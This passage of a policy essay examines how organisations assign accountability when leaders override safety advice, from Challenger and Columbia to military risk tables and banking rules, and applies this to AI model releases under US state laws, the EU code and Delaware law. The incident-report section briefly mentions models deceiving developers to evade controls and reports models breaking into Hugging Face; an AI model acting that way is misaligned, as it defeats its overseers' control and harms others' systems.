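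The objection is therefore a good one against any duty that depends on a reader with little reason to care. The rise in compliance is more encouraging, since it suggests that having to explain may affect decisions even when the explanations are poor. But some companies may have complied nominally because that was easier than defending a sensible exception. An executive might likewise accept a safety panel's bad advice without judging its merits, just to avoid writing a letter. A panel that is too cautious would then get its way more often than it should.

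The air quality cases are better evidence for safety panels because a court could reject a bad answer. In 2006 the EPA had lawyers and scientists to help write its explanation, and it knew that opponents would probably sue. The court still found that it had not dealt with particular evidence of harm. Formulaic answers persist when nobody can reject them, so a company's board could take the court's role by blocking a release until the chief executive has answered the panel's main points.

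A formulaic written answer also has some value after harm occurs, because it commits its signer to a stated reason, which silence does not. If an executive writes that "the evidence of misuse was weak", a forum can compare that sentence with the panel's test results and ask the executive what they meant.

Whoever drafts the duty can make boilerplate harder to use by requiring the decision-maker to name the finding he disputes, give his own figure beside the panel's, and describe what evidence would change his mind. Dunn's memo contains both specific and generic statements. His claim that there was substantial evidence that aducanumab reduces amyloid plaque was specific to that drug, and other scientists could check it. His assurance that the agency had used a "rigorous, science-based approach" would fit any FDA approval. A board or regulator that finds only generic statements should return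 the letter and ask for another.

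## Naming one person who accepts the risk

A forum can question written reasons more easily if one person signed them and had the authority to decide otherwise. Space agencies, armed forces and banks try to ensure this through risk acceptance, in which someone with the authority to do so formally decides to proceed despite a known remaining risk. People often cite the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 as the reason for such rules, although NASA officials and contractors had signed many forms before that launch.

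### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On 27 January its engineers heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold rubber is harder and closes a gap more slowly. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told NASA managers on a conference call that they should not launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

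The NASA managers on the call worked for the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, describes their response. George Hardy, a senior engineer, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before the flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger.

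Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Joseph Kilminster, one of the four, read out the case for launching. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

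Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had too little data about cold launches to prove either.

The people who made the final decision knew none of this. Reinartz reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and Aldrich to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to warn him that bad weather might stop ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered already resolved at his level. At nine the next morning the mission's managers met and discussed ice on the launch pad. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people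 on board.

Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers' recommendation against launching. Moore had the authority to stop the launch, but he did not know about that recommendation, so he did not override it and could truthfully plead ignorance. Kilminster's signature on the fax showed who had recommended the launch, but the fax presented this as Thiokol's recommendation and did not mention that the engineers still objected. The paperwork for the flight's earlier reviews had not mentioned the O-rings either, although Marshall had known for years that hot gas was damaging them.

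The most important decision that night may have been Reinartz's choice not to warn Aldrich that Thiokol might recommend a delay. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested the warning, and Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided against it. Nobody had to sign that decision. If NASA had required Reinartz to record it and his reasons, he might have called Aldrich instead.

### Vaughan's explanation

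The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to confirm that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains how the records led her to see the accident as a mistake rather than misconduct.

Much of her argument is about what words meant inside NASA. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each of the next six flights. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, so Mulloy had followed the procedure, but members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk" also alarmed the commission. It was NASA's standard wording for any danger that remained after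 the engineers had done what they could, and it appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle too.

Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight, analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, they took that as a reason to accept the same damage again, and later somewhat more. Managers made these decisions together with engineers, including the engineers who opposed the last launch. The doubts were then lost in NASA's reviews without anyone meaning to hide them, because a day of argument at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

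If Vaughan is right, one more signature from the same people would have changed nothing, because Mulloy believed what he was signing. Punishing him would also have left the process that misled him in place. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes Vaughan as writing that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

Her account explains the years before the accident better than the final night. It shows why Mulloy thought the O-rings were safe enough, but it does much less to excuse Reinartz, who had just heard a contractor recommend against a launch and whose deputy advised him to tell his superior. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. Mulloy could have followed the rules on waivers exactly, and the commission could still be right that the rules were bad because nothing required that every level of management be told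 about a waiver.

### What the Columbia inquiry recommended

In January 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damage destroyed Columbia when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it. "NASA inverted this burden of proof," the board wrote. Lund had described the Challenger conference in the same way 17 years earlier. A 40-minute briefing on the possible damage became a three-minute item when the mission's managers met.

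The board blamed NASA's structure as much as the managers. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers, so a manager who wanted to launch on time could approve the waiver needed to do so. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. NASA set up a safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but most safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were meant to check.

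The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards and alone could grant waivers from them. Board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by Warwick for Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power mattered because Marshall had never classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and so had never filed the reports that would have taken the problem to Aldrich. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

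An authority that bears no consequences for a delay has little reason to grant a waiver in a doubtful case. The board accepted this bias toward refusal to correct a bias toward granting waivers, which had contributed to two accidents. Like any panel with a veto, the authority would also have to answer for the waivers it refused.

### Who signs at NASA now

NASA gives this authority to individuals it appoints at several levels of the organisation, rather than to a single body of this kind. Some cover engineering, some safety and some the health of crews. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* nevertheless present the system as the implementation of the board's recommendation.

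NASA's risk management directive, *NPR 8000.4C*, requires processes for risk acceptance and accountability that are "clear, transparent, and definitive". When a safety risk remains, the programme or project manager accepts it and answers for that decision. The technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits, and the people who will be exposed to it, or their representative, must consent. On a crewed flight, that consent must come from the astronauts' representative, not the manager.

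At NASA, anyone who disagrees strongly enough with a decision can start a formal dissent. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a NASA training presentation, defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that a person judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. An older NASA presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, gave "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as an example of disagreement that does not qualify.

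The two sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their separate positions and recommendations. The next manager up decides, and the decision goes into the project's records. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level up to NASA's Administrator, and the technical authorities are responsible for seeing the dissent through the process. If somebody had used these rules, at least Aldrich would probably have heard about the O-rings. It is uncertain whether anyone would have used them, because Boisjoly worked for a contractor, felt he had done all he could, and accepted that managers had the right to decide. After two hours of argument, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and the engineers stayed silent. They would have found it harder to stay silent if he had asked each of them by name.

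A launch decision in June 2006 tested NASA's new arrangements. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could take refuge on the International Space Station, and that waiting would put more schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the flight's readiness certificate but did not fight the decision, largely because the crew had that refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

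One safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right about the risk. But before the launch, everyone could see who had decided, what his advisers had recommended and why he disagreed. If Discovery had been lost, Congress would have known whom to question and about what.

### How the US military matches the signature to the risk

NASA's example depended on a dispute important enough to reach the top. The US armed forces try to send each risk to the right level automatically, using a method from the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, a standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition includes a change from September 2023, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* in AcqNotes, a guide to defence procurement.

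For each hazard, engineers choose one of four categories for the worst credible result, from "catastrophic", which includes death, to "negligible". They then estimate how likely that result is during the life of one item, such as a vehicle. The standard combines the two in a table and gives the numerical ranges in an appendix.

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
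|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The department's procurement rules then set the rank of the person who must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, must accept a serious risk, and the top procurement official of the army, navy or other branch must accept a high risk. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes a requirement that a representative of the users formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high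 risk.

Suppose engineers find that a leaking fuel line could start a fire and kill the crew of a new army vehicle, and that each vehicle has a 1 in 500 chance of such a fire during its life. If the army buys 1,000 vehicles, it should expect about two fatal fires. The result is rated catastrophic and the probability occasional, which makes the risk high, so only the army's top procurement official can accept it. The programme manager could instead add a fire suppression system that cuts the chance to 1 in 20,000. The probability would then be rated remote and the risk serious, so the programme executive officer could accept it. The programme manager could accept the risk only if the chance were below 1 in a million.

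If vehicles in service catch fire more often than the engineers predicted, someone must sign again to accept the higher risk, and that person may need to be more senior. Under a rule like this, each new kind of O-ring damage could have required a decision from someone more senior at NASA instead of becoming a precedent.

A programme can still game the table by splitting one hazard into several. Suppose three different faults could each start the fire, each with a chance of 1 in 1,500. Together they make up the original 1 in 500, which is a high risk. If the manager lists them as three hazards, each is remote and therefore serious, and the top official never sees any of them. The bands are also so wide that a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing the crew needs the same signature as a 1 in 900,000 chance. A programme needs formal approval to use a different table, but it has plenty of influence over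 the estimates that go in. Someone outside the programme therefore has to check how it has grouped its hazards as well as how it has scored them.

### Duty holders after the Nimrod crash

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His Nimrod Review of October 2009 harshly criticised the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up a few years earlier, for missing the danger it should have identified. He also criticised a system in which responsibility for airworthiness had become so dispersed that it was hard to say who held it.

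The Ministry of Defence responded by creating a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and by appointing named duty holders. A delivery duty holder, often the commander of an air base, is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying there. An operating duty holder supervises several delivery duty holders, and a senior duty holder, normally the head of the service, sits at the top. All duty holders must keep the risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. A base commander who can't do this must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

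The American standard specifies who may accept a hazard in a piece of equipment, whereas a British duty holder remains accountable for as long as the aircraft flies. The British approach deals better with gradual changes, such as ageing parts or a shortage of mechanics, that people may not recognise as a new hazard. But the base commander doesn't control the budget for repairing a design fault. His main power is to ground the aircraft, which he may be reluctant to do during a war.

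It is hard to tell whether duty holders have made military flying safer. The new regulator arrived at about the same time, the ministry retired this type of Nimrod in 2010, and British forces later withdrew from Afghanistan. Any of these could have changed the number of accidents.

The ministry is part of the Crown, so safety inspectors cannot prosecute it under Britain's main workplace safety law and can only issue a formal censure. Individual officials do not have this immunity, so a duty holder could face trial over a risk that the ministry refused to pay to fix.

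### Senior managers in British banks

Britain applied a similar idea to banks after the financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall" by claiming not to know what happened below them and saying that decisions were made collectively. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016, and the government later extended it to most other financial firms.

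A regulator must approve each senior manager at a bank before they start the job. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is accountable for, and the bank must keep a map showing how all the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a senior manager is responsible for, the regulator can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that they failed to.

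Two cases show how this can work in practice. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. In April of the same year, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for not doing enough to check whether the supplier running the system was ready. Like the Challenger managers who received Kilminster's fax, Abarca had an assurance from a contractor, but under the regime he was personally accountable for testing it.

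Regulators have penalised only a handful of senior managers under these rules. This may mean that managers now take more care, or that regulators find it hard to prove a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Abarca was fined five years after the failure, when he had already left the bank. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and their answers don't show that banks take fewer bad risks. The Treasury was worried about the regime's cost, and in July 2025 it proposed halving the administrative burden.

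### Objections to a single name

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that many investigations find the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it, then stop once they have replaced both. An organisation that has already named one person responsible for a risk can do this even faster, which is a reason to be wary of all these systems. Abarca's case may be an example, because TSB's problems also involved its board and its supplier, and the bank's chief executive at the time appears to have received no public penalty.

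Defenders can answer that people choose a scapegoat after the harm, whereas a duty holder knows about the role beforehand and can ask for money, information or a delay. A good statement of responsibilities also protects the duty holder by showing what other people were responsible for. Being named does not settle whether someone was at fault, since Congress could have asked Griffin to explain the loss of a shuttle and still found his decision reasonable. An inquiry should also look at the organisation, as the board did, and naming one person makes this easier because someone has to answer the first questions.

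Naming one person works only if that person has real power over the decision. If a company makes its head of safety accountable for releases that the chief executive can order, the head of safety can only sign or resign. It is better to make the chief executive sign. British ministerial directions work this way, so an official who objects does not have to take responsibility for the minister's choice. If the signatory has authority but lacks information, as Moore did, the company has to make someone else accountable for providing it.

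Personal accountability may also make people too cautious. A duty holder who allows a fatal flight can expect an inquiry, while one who grounds a safe aircraft mostly inconveniences other people. In April 2014 the Royal Air Force stopped flying its air cadets' gliders because it could not show that they were airworthy, and two years later it announced a much smaller fleet. Some cadets left the organisation without ever flying in a glider. Grounding the gliders may have been the right decision, given the state of the records, but few people were likely to hold a duty holder to account for the lost flights.

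NASA's division of roles offers a partial remedy. The manager who accepts the risk also has to meet the schedule, so he bears the consequences of a delay, while the technical authority who must concur does not. Their biases partly offset each other. Having a forum review refusals as well as approvals would also help.

### What an AI company would have to specify

To adopt any of these systems, an AI company would need more than a name in its safety framework. It would also need a scale of risk to determine who signs, and the military table shows why it could not simply copy an existing one. In the invented example, six more weeks of work would cut a model's chance of causing $10bn of harm from 1% to 0.2%. Harm of that size is catastrophic. If one release counts as one item, its likelihood is "probable" before the work and "occasional" after it. Both ratings make the risk high, so the same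 person would sign whether or not the company did the work. The scale would place the decision at the top of the company but would not help decide whether to wait. The company would also have to add up the risks from the different ways a model could cause severe harm, or its staff could divide one high risk into several lower ones.

For a high risk, the named signatory should be the chief executive, who should not be able to delegate the signature. Someone whose budget and job do not depend on the chief executive should also have to agree. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not meet this condition, because leadership appoints its members for a year at a time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the decision with the chief executive under the 2025 policy, was not a separate check either.

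Consent is harder to carry over to AI companies. Astronauts and soldiers have representatives who can refuse a risk on their behalf, but nobody at an AI company represents the hospital patients who might be harmed if someone uses its model for a cyberattack. The company could ask an outside body to agree to the risk, but it would then be choosing who speaks for the public. A government would have a better claim to make that choice.

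The document should include the strongest objection in the objector's own words, so that nobody can turn a disputed recommendation into a unanimous one during a half-hour break. Any manager who decides not to pass a warning up should have to sign that decision too. Both requirements take little effort, and Moore might have learned about the O-rings under either of them.

Finally, the company would need to say when an acceptance expires. New test results, a successful jailbreak, a more capable version of the model or a change of chief executive should each require a new signature. Expiry works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can still restrict or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't get them back. Whoever signs that release accepts the risk for as long as people keep copies, so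 the company should require a more senior signatory and stronger evidence.

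## Laws and outside bodies that can call an AI company to account

A company that requires its chief executive to sign for a risky release can drop that requirement when it becomes inconvenient, but it can't drop a law. Several laws that apply to AI companies took effect in 2026 or will by 2029. Most cover safety practices but don't mention overrides.

Suppose that in March 2028 the safety panel at a large American AI company finds a new model's safeguards insufficient and advises six more weeks of work. The chief executive releases the model anyway, and nothing has gone wrong so far. Would anyone outside the company learn of the override, and could anyone impose a consequence?

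### Three states with nearly the same law

California was the first American state to pass a law on the most powerful AI models. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share one regulatory template.

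| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
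| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The company's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. When it releases one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

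None of these provisions requires a company to disclose that management rejected a panel's advice. In the example, the company would have to summarise its test results, and arguably the panel's finding that the safeguards were insufficient. But it could leave out the recommendation to wait six weeks. It could also redact material to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it described what kind of material it had removed and why, and kept the original for five years.

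The company may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It would break this rule if it announced that the panel had approved the release. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company could probably announce that "we judged the safeguards sufficient", since a chief executive can honestly disagree with a panel.

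The penalties apply to a company that fails to follow its own framework, so whether an override is punishable depends largely on what that framework says. OpenAI's framework lets leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so an override would not in itself break the law in any of the three states. A company that had promised never to release a model without its panel's consent could face a penalty for the same decision. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, though the reported reason was competition and there is no public sign that the law played a part.

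The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from one incident, but only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a person closely directed a model through an attack on a hospital's computers, the harm might not count, even if more than 50 patients died. A chief executive who overrode a warning about that kind of misuse might not have to account to the state for doing so.

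### What the penalties amount to

In the earlier invented example, waiting six weeks would cost the company $50m. California could demand at most $1m for each violation of the framework, which a company with annual revenue of $20bn earns in about 26 minutes. The state would have to prove 50 separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, to match the cost of the delay. New York would have to prove 18, because its maximum penalty rises to $3m after the first violation. New York's legislature originally set the limits at $10m and $30m but cut them in 2026 to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

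A chief executive who looked only at the penalty would release the model. But a company may still take the laws seriously, because a lawsuit by an attorney general would be embarrassing and could expose documents that other people then use.

The RAISE Act does not give people harmed by the model a right to sue the company. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. The company could therefore raise the problem of many hands as a defence, though it might not succeed.

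New York also makes each large developer file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The company must identify its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries, but not the person who approved a particular release. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. If that power is broad enough, the office could ask companies to add the name of the person who makes release decisions.

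### Incident reports

An override is not a "critical safety incident", so a company would report the release only if something went wrong afterwards. An incident usually has to involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's models physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is doubtful whether California's rule required a report.

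The public may learn little even when a company reports an incident. The company must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, but not who decided to release the model or what advice they had. All three states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. State officials can pass individual reports to other parts of government, so a legislature could use one to start an inquiry.

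### What an overruled employee can do

A Californian official is most likely to learn of an override from someone on the panel. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which should include most members of a safety panel. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that it has breached the Act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

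The danger test may be hard for a panel member to apply. If the panel put the chance of a $10bn disaster at 1%, she would have to decide whether that was a specific and substantial danger without knowing whether a court would agree. Reporting a breach of the framework would be easier, but an override is not a breach if the framework allows it.

The protection also depends on whom she tells. It does not cover talking to journalists or to an outside evaluator, so it would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, which he says led OpenAI to dismiss him. California's general whistleblower law still applies, including to employees who do not work on these risks, but it too mainly covers reporting suspected violations of law to officials and people within the company.

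SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a case against a company that dismissed her after she made a protected report. She has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, which would be difficult if it gave no written reasons at the time. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up.

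A less risky option is the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company must update the person who made the report monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A panel member can therefore get a warning to the board even if the chief executive doesn't want the directors to see it. But the warning could take up to three months to reach them, which is a long time if the model has already been released, and the report may not stay anonymous when only a handful of people could have made it.

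None of the RAISE Act's section headings mention whistleblowers, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general law. Illinois has whistleblower rules for covered employees, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's internal reporting duties as "enhanced".

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Of the three states, only Illinois will have outsiders regularly check developers' records. It is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that breaks the Act faces penalties only if the attorney general brings a case (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

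The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company substantially complied. The report must describe any material deviation and the rationale for it, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated and "empowered" senior staff to carry them out.

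That last requirement could reveal an override. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the panel, an override is not a deviation from it. But an auditor who has to judge whether the senior safety staff are empowered would have good reason to ask how often leadership rejected their advice. A cautious auditor, though, could check only that the company had appointed someone and given them a job description. The Act does not settle which approach is right, so the first few audits may matter a great deal.

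The public would learn of the override slowly. If the chief executive released the model in March 2028 and the auditor delivered the report in December, the company would have until January 2029 to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act also entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general to a redacted copy, and allows for the possibility that they may hold an unredacted one. If the company redacted the passage about the override, it would have to describe the kind of material it had removed and give its reasons, so the attorney general could at least see that something was missing.

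California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026 but did not require companies to hire one. Under AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law must register with the state from January 2029. An individual can't work on an audit of anything they were materially responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months, or look for a job there during the audit. The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety protocols and describe any important gaps in access. The report goes to the company, and this law doesn't require the company to show it to anyone else.

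SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no company has to use one of these organizations. The organizations must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and independence, but not on what they found at the companies.

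SB 813 could still affect a lawsuit after harm. The fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm, so a company would want to show a court that it had been audited. But if the auditor had noted that the chief executive ignored the panel, the injured person's lawyers would want the rest of the report. An audit therefore protects a company less reliably than it might hope, which might put some companies off commissioning one.

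### The EU code and fines on the company

The European Union comes closest to requiring a company to explain how it made a decision. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

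Signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk among their supervisory board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers. The code sets out four tasks: overseeing how the company handles the risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a company to leave its panel without the means to test a model properly.

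A signatory also sends the AI Office a report on each covered model. The company must explain in the report why the remaining risk is acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including any part outside evaluators played. In the example, an honest description would probably have to mention that the panel advised against the release. But the code does not expressly require the company to report internal dissent, so a company could try writing only that leadership had "considered input from its safety experts". The AI Office can ask for more information, and since August 2026 it has had the power to require it.

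The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore know about an override for years before the public did.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, which is far more than the American states can. A company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m. If we ignore the exchange rate, about a one in 12 chance of that fine should deter a chief executive who wants to avoid a delay costing $50m. In California, a single penalty wouldn't deter the same executive even if it were certain. But the Commission has to show that the company broke the AI Act intentionally or negligently, and neither overruling a panel nor failing to follow the code is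 automatically a breach.

The company pays the fine, not the executive who made the decision, so the loss falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the panel's advice. The executive may lose a bonus or a job, but only if the board decides so. Britain's regulators were able to fine Carlos Abarca personally over TSB's failed move to a new computer system, but the AI Office has no comparable power over an AI company's chief executive. The EU could have copied the British approach, since the code already requires companies to work out who is responsible for what.

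### What directors must do with a warning

American company law can hold individual directors liable, although normally only shareholders can sue under it. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight over the past 30 years.

The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250m to settle claims arising from illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored its reports. Shareholders have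 to show bad faith, not just negligence, and for two decades their claims nearly always failed.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell got past this obstacle. Listeria in the company's products had killed three people in 2015. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

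The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem and did not ask whether the aircraft should stay in service. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had both failed to set up a system and ignored a warning. The directors then settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid.

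The safety of a frontier model is mission critical for a company that makes little else. A board that could not hear from its safety panel would closely resemble Blue Bell's. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that executives also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. An executive who sees a serious warning must deal with it or report it upwards, which is roughly what Stanley Reinartz failed to do before the Challenger launch.

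The Delaware duty does not make directors follow the panel's advice. If they read it, ask questions and back the chief executive for a plausible business reason, a court will normally leave their decision alone, even after a disaster. They have less protection if the release breaks the law, because a director may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit. California's SB 53 therefore does more than impose a $1m penalty. By making it illegal for a company to depart from its own framework, it gives shareholders in Delaware companies a much stronger argument against directors who knew of a departure and did nothing.

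The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people its model harmed. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But Delaware law does not give members of the public a claim against the directors based on that purpose. Private companies also have fewer shareholders who might want to sue, since many of their shareholders are investors or employees who would lose money if the case hurt the company.

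### Why lawyers may prefer that nobody writes it down

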